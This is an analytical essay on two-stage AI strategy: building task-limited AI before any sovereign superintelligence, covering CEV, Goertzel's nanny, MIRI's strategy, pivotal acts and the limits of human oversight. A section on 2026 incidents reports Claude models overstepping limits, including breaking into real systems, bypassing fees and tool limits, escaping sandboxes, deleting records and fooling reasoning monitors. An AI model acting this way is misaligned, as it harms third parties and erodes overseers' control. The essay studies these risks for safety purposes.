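# Building task-limited AI first and deferring any sovereign superintelligence

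## What a two-stage plan is and where the idea came from

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Researchers who expect someone to build one have argued for more than two decades about what it should do, and in what order. Some of their plans have two stages. In the first, people use AI systems with limited tasks, perhaps together with international agreements, to reach a point where nobody can soon cause a catastrophe by building unsafe AI. In the second, possibly generations later, people consider whether to launch a superintelligence that acts on its own authority.

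*Task-limited AI* carries out orders from humans, each bounded in scope, effort and duration. A *sovereign* is a superintelligence that pursues open-ended, long-term goals in the world without waiting for orders. The *acute risk period* is the time in which some actor could soon cause a catastrophe by building unsafe advanced AI. The *stable period* runs from the end of the acute risk period to the launch of any sovereign.

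### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The word "sovereign" in this sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, part of Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, covers three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, already superhuman at arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, as an industrial robot does. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives, which may be long-range. An automated trading system is a very small-scale example, since it buys and sells all day without human approval.

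Bostrom's remaining type is the tool, a system that its designers did not intend to be goal-directed. The standard example, which Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 16*, is Google Maps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out in 2012 that the program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver then decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and act on the result. Bostrom doubts that this difference would hold for highly capable systems, because a strong enough search for good plans starts to look like the pursuit of a goal.

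Task-limited AI is roughly Bostrom's genie with explicit limits. Bostrom grants that the line between genies and sovereigns is thin, since each type could more or less imitate the others, so they don't differ in what they can ultimately do. A genie ordered to "keep humanity flourishing" with no end date is a sovereign in practice. Grace suggests that sorting systems into these types conflates two separate questions, how goal-directed a system is and how much continuing say humans have in what it does. The second question matters more for a two-stage plan.

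A sovereign's errors may be impossible to correct. A system that picks actions by how well they serve a goal will rate any change to that goal as a bad outcome, since the changed system would do less for the original goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), writing that a self-modifying AI with a fixed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) won't let anyone tamper with that function. People normally repair a faulty program by stopping it and editing it, but they would probably fail if a superintelligence resisted.

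A sovereign that works exactly as its designers intend also gives them no chance to correct it. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes this autonomous type as "intended to neither require nor accept further direction". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. If the designers got the goal slightly wrong, the system keeps putting more and more effort into the wrong thing. Arbital's usual example of a task-limited AI is one that, when someone asks for one pink car, paints one car pink and stops. The operators of a task-limited system that works as intended can look at the result before they give the next order, although a badly specified task can still do irreversible harm.

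*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reduces the choice to building an AI so good that nobody ever wants to stop it or building one that people can stop and redirect. Alexander adds that nobody realistically expects to achieve the first option on the first try, or even the thousandth.

### The sovereign first

In 2004, though, Yudkowsky planned to pursue coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) on the first try. CEV is roughly what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The 2004 paper proposed it as the goal for a superintelligence that the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, hoped to build. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

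Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would ask for box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. A CEV system would extrapolate the wishes of all humanity in this way, correcting far more than one fact, and would act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a system that would stop people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that however much they learned, but would not intervene over pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them.

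The 2004 plan included precautions. The programmers did not need a perfect definition, because CEV was an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would first work out what should replace it. A young system that found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate would call a programmer or shut itself down. The programmers might also appoint a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer yes or no. The programmers could halt the project but not adjust the result to their taste. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After the last decision, the programmers would have no special role, and any later correction would have to come from inside the system.

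In the paper, Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of receiving a solution from outside. Yudkowsky answered that the CEV system would itself give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The idea of a protected interval was already there, but unlike in a two-stage plan, the sovereign came first and provided it. This was partly because the paper assumed that careless builders would soon create superintelligence and that the careful project had to finish first. A later Yudkowsky post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, still contrasted just two outcomes of rapid AI self-improvement: a badly built AI whose values at some point freeze forever, and a "Friendly AI" built with deep insight.

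### An early plan with a pause in it

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a plan with the order reversed. It starts with an AI only mildly smarter than people, by which Goertzel means a gap perhaps as large as the one between humans and apes. This AI would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, help to end disease and scarcity, and have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel picked for convenience, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

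Goertzel's case for the nanny rests on five premises: nobody can halt technological progress; progress lets smaller groups do greater damage; humans are losing the ability to monitor it; a nanny is much easier to build than a technology that reliably produces a good transition to superintelligence; and a permanent brake on technology would be undesirable. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, relaxes the last premise by also considering a nanny that holds off superintelligence forever.

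According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a Friendly AI. Goertzel had already answered a stronger version of this objection, that the nanny would actually be harder to build. He thought the really hard problem was keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly rewrites itself, and the nanny doesn't rewrite itself this way. This is a fair but partial reply, because the nanny is not task-limited. It has a standing mandate over the whole planet and resists changes to its goals, so a mistake in those goals could last for its whole term. Goertzel added an instruction to stay open to the possibility that it was misreading its goals, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too. The objection seems weaker against a system that does one job and stops.

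### Why the order changed

Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, later recommended such a system. It describes CEV as a target that everyone in a project might accept for their "second AI", and says the first should probably be a task AGI, its name for task-limited AI. By accepting CEV, the project's members would agree in advance on what to do once the immediate danger has passed.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why the bounded system might be easier to make safe:

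- It can put questions to its users before and during a task, provided that it recognises an ambiguous situation as ambiguous.
- It needs only enough power for the job at hand, so its builders can try to limit its abilities. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Each task ends. The system uses a limited amount of effort in a limited region of space and time, and more effort doesn't make the outcome count as better.
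- Its builders have less to specify. Describing "cure cancer" to a machine, without dead patients or other side effects, is hard but may be simpler than describing everything that people value.

CEV is also difficult because it is an open-ended mission with a recursive definition. Even phrases such as "know more" carry value judgements, so a project might first have to build an AI that learns what people mean by their instructions and then tell it to carry out CEV. Arbital says CEV could make sense as a first target if it is formally simpler than it looks and AGI is unusually far off. If AGI is 20 years away or less, it recommends a task AGI and "some relatively simple pivotal act", a single action that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's chances.

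Building task-limited AI first only reduces the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", in Arbital's phrasing. It also creates a moral hazard, because the people who control a task-limited AI face temptation every time they give an order, whereas those who control a sovereign's design face it mainly while they are building it, before they have unusual power.

The size of the safety gain is disputed. The best argument against a large gain comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in the comments on the same entry. He imagines modifying any safe genie so that it rarely consults a human and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. Christiano argues that the modified system fails catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the original genie would have failed anyway. If so, and if bad predictions mostly cause harmless errors, then live human orders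 add little safety. They also have a major drawback, because a human has to take part in every medium- or long-term decision.

Yudkowsky replied that a cautious, low-impact genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-run effects of AI burrito-making. That should be much easier than predicting human judgement in full. Yudkowsky put more than 50% probability on a sovereign being much harder to build, but gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty lying in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. In that case, going on to build a sovereign would add perhaps 1% to the difficulty, and most of the technical argument for two stages would disappear.

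### MIRI's strategic background of 2017

A different argument for waiting does not depend on that gap. MIRI (2017) made it in a December fundraising post with a section on the world's strategic situation. MIRI started from the desired result, asked for the most likely way it could come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do immediately.

The argument starts from the goal of a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like, and that rushing to settle on one conception of it would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period to improve its judgement and, among other things, solve alignment for fully autonomous AI. The acute risk period must end first, because irreversible choices made under time pressure would go badly.

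Ending the acute risk period requires some risk-reducing technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. It therefore thought the technology would most likely come from a project that used task-based AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks. Such a project would need a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with no more capability than the job requires. To build one, it would need a lead over its competitors, strong security, trustworthy command and a detailed understanding of what each part of its system was doing. MIRI worked on the last step in this chain of requirements, which was to steer the field early towards kinds of AI that people can understand and align. It did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions.

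A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. It was not MIRI's own work plan, as some readers had thought, and MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. MIRI used "minimal aligned" to mean that developers should put maximum effort into safety while keeping capabilities low, and that the design should still fail safely if the system turned out much smarter than they intended. Some readers had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned", as though a weak system could excuse careless safety work.

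Given the first correction, the list describes the most likely route to success, assuming success, and does not estimate how likely success is. MIRI also mentioned other routes that it thought less probable but worth some effort. The post did not explain why MIRI's view had changed since 2004. A commenter on the clarifications, crediting the point to Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, complained that MIRI had never said why it moved from a one-step view to a two-step one. The Arbital entries give reasons for preferring a bounded system but do not explain what changed anyone's mind.

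By 2023 MIRI had changed its approach to the first stage again and was seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It still spoke of ending the acute risk period.

### Five premises

With the history set aside, a two-stage plan depends on five claims:

1. A bounded system is easier to make safe than a sovereign.
2. Such a system, alone or together with agreements, is strong enough to stabilise the world.
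3. The stability lasts long enough.
4. The time improves the later decision.
5. Someone can legitimately make that decision.

The plan fails if any one of its five premises fails. If the world stays stable for a century but people learn nothing, they have only postponed the same gamble. If they learn a great deal but have no legitimate way to decide, they may end up with a sovereign that serves whoever held the controls. Even people who are fairly confident in each premise should be less confident that all five hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability that all five hold is about 59%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and a low total would not by itself favour going straight to a sovereign, because its builders would have to get both the goal and the engineering right the first time.

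Making the second premise true also tends to make the first harder to satisfy, because each ability that engineers add to help the system stabilise the world is one more thing they must make safe. MIRI tries to satisfy both premises by calling for the bare minimum of capability. This works only if some level of ability is high enough for the job and still low enough for people to control.

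## Choosing the first system and setting its limits

MIRI's call for the bare minimum of capability depends on engineers being able to hold a system to a chosen limit. They could limit at least six things: how far a task's effects reach, how long the task lasts, how much effort goes into it, which subjects the system covers, how well it models people, and how much it does without approval. Arbital gives four reasons for preferring a bounded system: it can ask questions, it needs less power, its tasks end, and its builders have less to specify. All four depend on limits like these, but each limit also rules out some work that the first stage may need.

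### Six things to limit

Arbital calls a limit on scope "low impact", which means getting a job done while changing as little else as possible. If a low-impact system misunderstands its order, the damage should stay local, where people can see it and perhaps repair it. But impact is hard to define. Yudkowsky warns that a naive definition could lead a system to reorganise everything within reach to minimise its "impact". The first-stage job is also meant to have an enormous effect, since ending the acute risk period changes what every government and AI company can do. Yudkowsky suggests that the system avoid needless effects and report the large ones it expects, so that people can check them before it acts.

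A time limit gives each job an end. If the system has no goals beyond that point, it has little reason to protect itself or stockpile resources for later. But some first-stage work, such as watching for hidden attempts to build dangerous AI, has no natural end. If operators renew a monitoring order every month for fifty years, the system starts to resemble Goertzel's AI nanny.

The system's effort needs its own limit, because even a small goal can absorb any amount of effort. Suppose a system scores 1 if a particular car ends up pink and 0 if it doesn't, and picks the plan with the highest expected score. The expected score is the probability that the car ends up pink, and the system can always raise that a little with a second coat, a guard on the garage, or cameras to catch anyone who might repaint it. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% counts as an improvement no matter how much the extra steps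 harm everyone else. Arbital uses the term "mild optimization" for not trying very hard to maximise the score, which is the property this system lacks. Accepting any plan with a 99% chance of success isn't enough, since a drastic plan could also meet that threshold. A system that gives up easily is also poorly suited to a problem that nobody else has been able to solve.

Engineers could also keep a system ignorant of certain subjects. A vaccine-designing system that knew nothing about computer security would struggle to break out of its own server. Arbital describes the research problem as building an AI that never learns what is in a certain basement, and never wants to, however much else it learns. This is hard because a strong reasoner can often work out one subject from another. It also makes the system less useful, because useful jobs require knowledge of several subjects. For example,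 checking compliance with a treaty on AI chips takes knowledge of chips, networks, shipping and probably of people who cheat.

Arbital uses the term "behaviorist genie" for an AI that knows very little about people. It might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology, but it would have at most a crude model of the engineers giving it orders. Manipulating people is much harder without a model of them, so this limit would remove a whole class of danger. But the AI couldn't help with diplomacy or persuasion, and its operators would lose the easiest way of telling it what to do. Current language models are close to the opposite. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is a large part of why they can usually work out what a vague request means. A system without this knowledge might not notice that an order was ambiguous, so it wouldn't ask for clarification.

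The remaining limit is on autonomy. The least autonomous system is an oracle, which only answers questions. Systems with somewhat more autonomy propose each step and wait for approval. This gives people a chance to catch mistakes, but it makes them the slowest part of the process, and they may approve plans they don't understand.

There are many ways to get a limit wrong, so Yudkowsky recommends first listing all the problems with building a sovereign, then checking which of them a particular bounded design makes easier. Starting with the bounded design makes it too easy to leave problems off the list.

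### How much safety do human orders add?

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about autonomy. Christiano describes a "pseudo-genie", a modified genie that predicts most of its orders instead of asking for them. His weak claim is that a catastrophe can happen only if a prediction is inaccurate or the original genie is flawed.

Christiano makes the strong claim that, if the human behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction would lead to catastrophe. For example, he expects that a pseudo-genie would not predict an order that foreseeably kills the person giving it, because even a crude model of human beings gets that right. He is concerned about an AI that competently pursues alien goals, and he doesn't see why wrong guesses about what someone wants would produce one. He makes an exception for an AI that believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence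 is about to replace the human, since such an AI might predict very strange orders.

He also thinks the effort of keeping humans involved could grow exponentially, because people making long-term decisions will want advice from AI systems, and those systems may need human decisions of their own. A fixed increase, even a hundredfold one, would be easier to accept.

Yudkowsky more or less accepts the weak claim, but expects that most genies worth building would fail to predict their users at the most critical moments. He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The prediction was reasonable given the AI's data, but the person sees it as a ridiculous mistake. For Yudkowsky, such cases are the reason to keep a human involved.

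He is more worried about small errors that accumulate. If a person has a 1% chance of objecting in any given round of orders, "no objection" is always the best single guess. A system that always acts on its best guess would therefore go through 100 rounds without an objection, while a real person would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once. A pseudo-genie could avoid this error by drawing its predictions at random according to their probabilities, but that wouldn't help with the barrels, where the probabilities themselves are wrong.

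Yudkowsky also suspects that Christiano is assuming away the hardest part. A design that looks for proposals a person would approve may find an extreme one that the person approves by mistake, and people die even though the system predicted the approval accurately.

Christiano concludes that live orders add "relatively little safety at a great cost". Yudkowsky thinks they could add a lot of safety in early systems, which will lack human abilities such as judging other people. But he concedes to Christiano that if a genie could reliably predict all of its orders, removing the human would take much less work than building the genie did. So the value of live orders depends largely on how well the first system predicts people, which is an empirical question.

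Even if Christiano is right, it does not follow that a sovereign is safe. The pseudo-genie still carries out short-term objectives that it expects people to give, so its limits on scope and time can stay in place. His argument also matters less to a project that needs a few dozen large decisions than to one that maintains a stable period for decades, because people would find it very hard to keep approving everything for that long.

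### Candidates for the first system

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that developers should not combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A protein-folding program is acceptable under this rule because it is superhuman in only one field and takes no actions. A self-driving car is also acceptable because, although it acts for itself, it only drives. A system that could replace a skilled employee in most jobs would break the rule. Aguirre wants governments to enforce it by limiting computing power.

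The test is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to read an AI's goals. Its weakness is that autonomy takes little work to add. A programmer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent in less than a day by writing a loop that executes its answers and feeds back the results. Companies already sell general-purpose models that work this way for hours.

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose an AI without autonomy in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" builds theories to explain what it observes and uses them to answer questions with explicit probabilities. It has no goals in the world. They suggest using it to speed up research, and to check the actions that AI agents propose and block those too likely to cause harm. They also suggest that it could eventually help people build superintelligence more safely,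 which fits a two-stage plan well.

Removing goals takes care, because a system's predictions can still influence the world. If a bank's customers read a forecast that the bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for accuracy during training could learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. They also consider restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Even if all this works, the Scientist AI can't stabilise anything by itself. People have to act on its answers, or it has to supervise agents that do, and those agents need limits as well.

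Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, would let the system act autonomously but limit its goal. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he argues for a system whose central goal is to do what its human principals mean by their instructions, and to check with them when it matters. They can tell it to stop, explain its plans or accept a correction, so a flaw elsewhere in its goals might be fixable. Developers also have commercial reasons to build such a system. However, it has all three of Aguirre's properties, and it has no other safeguard if its instruction-following is slightly wrong. Even if it follows instructions correctly, only those instructions limit what it does.

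Microsoft's proposal is closer to Aguirre's. In a 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who has led the company's AI work, described a "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems with superhuman skill in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, and deliberate limits on their autonomy. A medical superintelligence would save many lives, but it wouldn't stop a rival from building something reckless. It would help a two-stage plan mostly indirectly, since people who already have good medicine may feel less pressure to rush into the second stage.

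The choice of candidate depends on who will do the stabilising. If governments do it by agreement, they mainly need analysis, and something like the Scientist AI seems the best fit. A single project that aims to end the acute risk period with new technology probably needs a system more like Herd's, which is much harder to limit.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

Task-limited AI has to keep to its limits even when they get in the way of the task. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a good deal of evidence on whether AI does this, and much of it is discouraging.

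Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released in October, describes the milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or a fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs that contained them, so it is unclear from the report how common this behaviour is.

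Cybersecurity tests can measure how often a model exceeds its intended scope. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, which involved retrieving one protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, and affected real people and organisations.

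In September Anthropic had assessed four other incidents from similar exercises, in which a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight. It did find that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation.

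This is awkward for a two-stage plan. "Find this piece of data" is about as bounded as a goal can be, and the models kept to it, but nothing effectively limited the means they used. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and in one of them an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. So a task-limited system also needs a limit on effort and an easy way to report that it can't finish.

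One of the four incidents is relevant to the pseudo-genie. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the model could reach it from the exercise network. When researchers reran parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In effect, it had wrongly predicted that it had permission instead of asking, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This counts against Christiano's expectation that such errors are mostly harmless, though the testers had also given the model false information about its internet access. The incident doesn't contradict his narrower claim about catastrophes, since the model was not pursuing an alien goal.

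Several facts limit what can be concluded from these incidents. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products, and in the four September cases the instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further incident of similar severity. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

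Sandbox tests support the same conclusion. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, tools and networks an agent can reach, and Anthropic deliberately weakened it for these tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Models reach outside the sandbox more often than they misuse what is there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases when something there would help with the task. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this rate by up to 96%.

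That is a large improvement in a short time, but 3.1% is still high for a system that has to stabilise the world. If the scenarios were independent, a system with that rate would have about an even chance of at least one violation in 22 of them. The rate per task should be lower in ordinary work, which is less tempting than these tests. But a first-stage system would be more capable, and one violation could matter far more.

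It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that a model believes are real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Tests could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better in reality. Anthropic became less confident after the incidents, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises its assessment of catastrophic risk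 from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

### Signs that a system is no longer task-limited

An overseer can't see a system's goals directly and has to rely on what it does. These signs seem the most useful:

- The system acquires things that its order doesn't call for, such as accounts, credentials, money or computing power. These help with almost any goal, so an overseer should ask about them even when the task is going well.
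- It gets around restrictions without reporting them. Using a link shortener to evade a web tool's limits is trivial in itself, but the same habit in a more capable system could defeat a more important restriction.
- Its effort keeps rising after the task is finished, or after it becomes clear that no permitted method will work.
- It interferes with what people know. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gives examples from case studies: altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. They are more serious than recklessness, because they can show a model pursuing a motivation of its own against its instructions.
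- Its explanations don't hold up when someone checks them separately. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from its incident without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Monitors that read the model's reasoning missed this incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. Overseers therefore need some monitors that judge only the actions.
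- The orders themselves get broader. "Inspect this data centre by Friday" can become "keep all data centres safe" without any malfunction in the machine. Overseers can catch this by reading the orders and checking that each one still has an end date, a budget and a result that somebody can inspect.

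## Securing a stable world, and how much power that takes

The first stage of a two-stage plan has to end the acute risk period, so an AI could keep to every limit its builders set and still be of no use to the plan. An action that ends this period is called a pivotal act. Researchers disagree about how powerful an AI must be to carry one out, and about who, if anyone, should plan to. Some also worry that an AI powerful enough to keep the whole world stable would no longer be task-limited in any meaningful sense.

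### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital reserves the term "pivotal act" for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes anything that helps only a little or only for a while. Raemon's forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* repeats the definition because people had picked up the term from context and were using it for anything that might delay AGI by a few years or decades.

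Arbital illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. A few cards are aces, which stand for superintelligences; red aces are good outcomes and black aces are disasters. The many other cards stand for lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and stock-trading software. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace or some other card ends the game. Most cards change nothing, because they leave the same aces in the deck. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that permanently keeps all aces out of the deck would matter enormously, though it wouldn't necessarily be good. A two-stage plan is meant to stop the dealing long enough to remove the black aces.

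The strictness is meant to rule out arguments that tie a minor influence to AI risk through a chain of plausible steps. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step might be true, but truckers' jobs are only one of a great many things that affect relations between countries. By contrast, an AI that let researchers do centuries of work in a few years, perhaps by uploading their minds, would change the situation by itself.

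A drawback of the definition is that it encourages people to look for one dramatic action. A commenter on Raemon's post objected that engineers mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic actions. A nuclear power plant is safe because its designers intervened in many places and added layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that AGI is a new kind of event and that general rules about complex systems leave out nearly everything known about it. The power plant comparison seems useful to me only where people can contain a first failure, and much of the two sides' disagreement is about whether people could contain a failure of advanced AI.

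Delay is a borderline case. In a discussion titled *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant asks why ten extra years wouldn't count as pivotal to someone who expects AI to kill everybody within six months to two years, since that person would have 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. In his answer to Raemon, Bensinger says a delay counts if it comes with something that turns the extra time into a good outcome. If a second plan is sure to work in six years, a six-year delay is enough. Otherwise the delay has to be able to last as long as necessary. By this test, the first stage of a two-stage plan is pivotal only if it lasts indefinitely or the extra time leads to a better decision.

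### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act is enough

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, debated how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, only a very few groups would have AGI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if they ran it at a high enough level of intelligence. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent this within that period.

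Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines to melt all GPUs, the chips used to train and run most advanced AI. He uses it to indicate roughly how much power the job takes. He does not recommend it, because the machines would have to work in the open world, where the builders would need to get many details right, and this would make the system needlessly hard to align. He says he has an easier act in mind but doesn't name it, which makes his estimate hard for others to check.

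MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, also by Yudkowsky, argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning pivotal acts that an AI could carry out while being too weak to do serious harm. The argument is roughly that if human ability were enough to stop other AI developers, people could do it today. They can't, because those developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. The AI must therefore do something that people could not have worked out, and a system that can do this is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its operators actively keep it that way.

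The builders also couldn't train a system by letting it repeatedly try and fail to melt the world's GPUs, because people would notice the first attempt. They would have to train it on safer tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a much more dangerous one.

Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than nanotechnology, because it seems to require an AI that writes AI code and understands human psychology in great detail. He much preferred an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. He said that if such a system could carry out a pivotal act, pursuing it would take priority over all other research, but nobody in the debate could think of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

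I think the weakest step is the claim that people can't do the job today. Governments could close every large AI data centre with police and electricians if they agreed to. They lack that agreement, and a fairly weak AI might help them reach it, for example by making inspections cheaper or giving officials a demonstration of what is coming. Yudkowsky scorns using AI to improve public debate, and argues that even if every powerful actor held back, this would only buy time unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide. But MIRI itself was seeking an international halt by 2023, which makes sense only if ordinary political power has some chance of working. His argument does support the narrower conclusion that no weak AI would allow one project to stop all the others against their will.

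### The coherence objection

Suppose that stabilising the world really does take enormous power. A critic could then argue that a two-stage plan defeats itself:

1. The world is stable only while somebody stops every dangerous AI project, wherever it is.
2. Stopping them all takes lasting, worldwide power that nobody can effectively resist.
3. A system with that much power is a sovereign in effect, whatever its designers call it.
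4. Therefore the plan has to begin by building the thing it was supposed to put off.

Premise 1 is too strong. If people could contain the damage from an unsafe AI, they wouldn't need to prevent every unsafe AI. A reader of Andrew Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay against planning such acts, suggested that the first safe AI could protect people by deploying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals compromise. But the reader conceded that safety measures take time and money, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

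Enforcement also doesn't have to be perfect. If there is a 1% chance each year that a dangerous project gets through and nobody can contain it, the chance of fifty years without a disaster is about 61%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 95%. Premise 1 is more plausible if it refers to nearly every project, but that is still a very demanding standard.

The power that premise 2 requires depends on how early the enforcer acts. An ordinary police force can stop a project that hasn't finished training its AI, because the project still consists of people, chips and a power supply. A superhuman AI that has already escaped may be impossible to stop without another AI of similar ability. Early detection can make up for a lack of strength, at least while dangerous projects are large enough to find. Yudkowsky expects detection to get harder every year, because better algorithms reduce the computing power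 needed to build the same AI. If he's right, inspectors who start with large data centres might eventually have to search private homes, or else governments would have to restrict the research as well.

Premise 2 also doesn't require a single holder of the power. Twenty governments together might be irresistible even if no single government or machine is.

Premise 3 confuses power with authority. A system can be extremely powerful and still wait for orders. A nuclear-armed submarine could destroy a country, but it doesn't decide what the world should look like. Still, the critic has a point about any AI that nobody can switch off and that has a permanent order to keep the world free of unsafe AI.

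Even when all three premises hold, the enforcer may be much simpler to specify than the postponed sovereign, since it needs only a workable definition of a dangerous AI project. If that definition were faulty, the enforcer might shut down hospital computers for a century. That would be terrible, but people could still have a good future if they were eventually able to replace the enforcer.

### Strength, duration, discretion and revocability

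Four properties of an enforcer can vary separately, but the objection treats them as though they always came together. Its *strength* is how much it can do to people who resist. Its *duration* is how long it keeps acting. Its *discretion* is how much it chooses its own aims. Its *revocability* is how easily people can stop it, replace it or take its powers back. These properties can vary separately in human institutions too. A Roman dictator, for example, had sweeping powers, but normally for six months at most.

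An AI that destroyed the world's AI chips and then stopped would be very powerful but would act only briefly. Factories can make more chips, so somebody would have to repeat the act or prevent people from buying and building new hardware, and either would turn a single task into an ongoing one. A one-off act can end the acute risk period only if its effects last without further enforcement, or if people use the time it gives them to set up something that does last.

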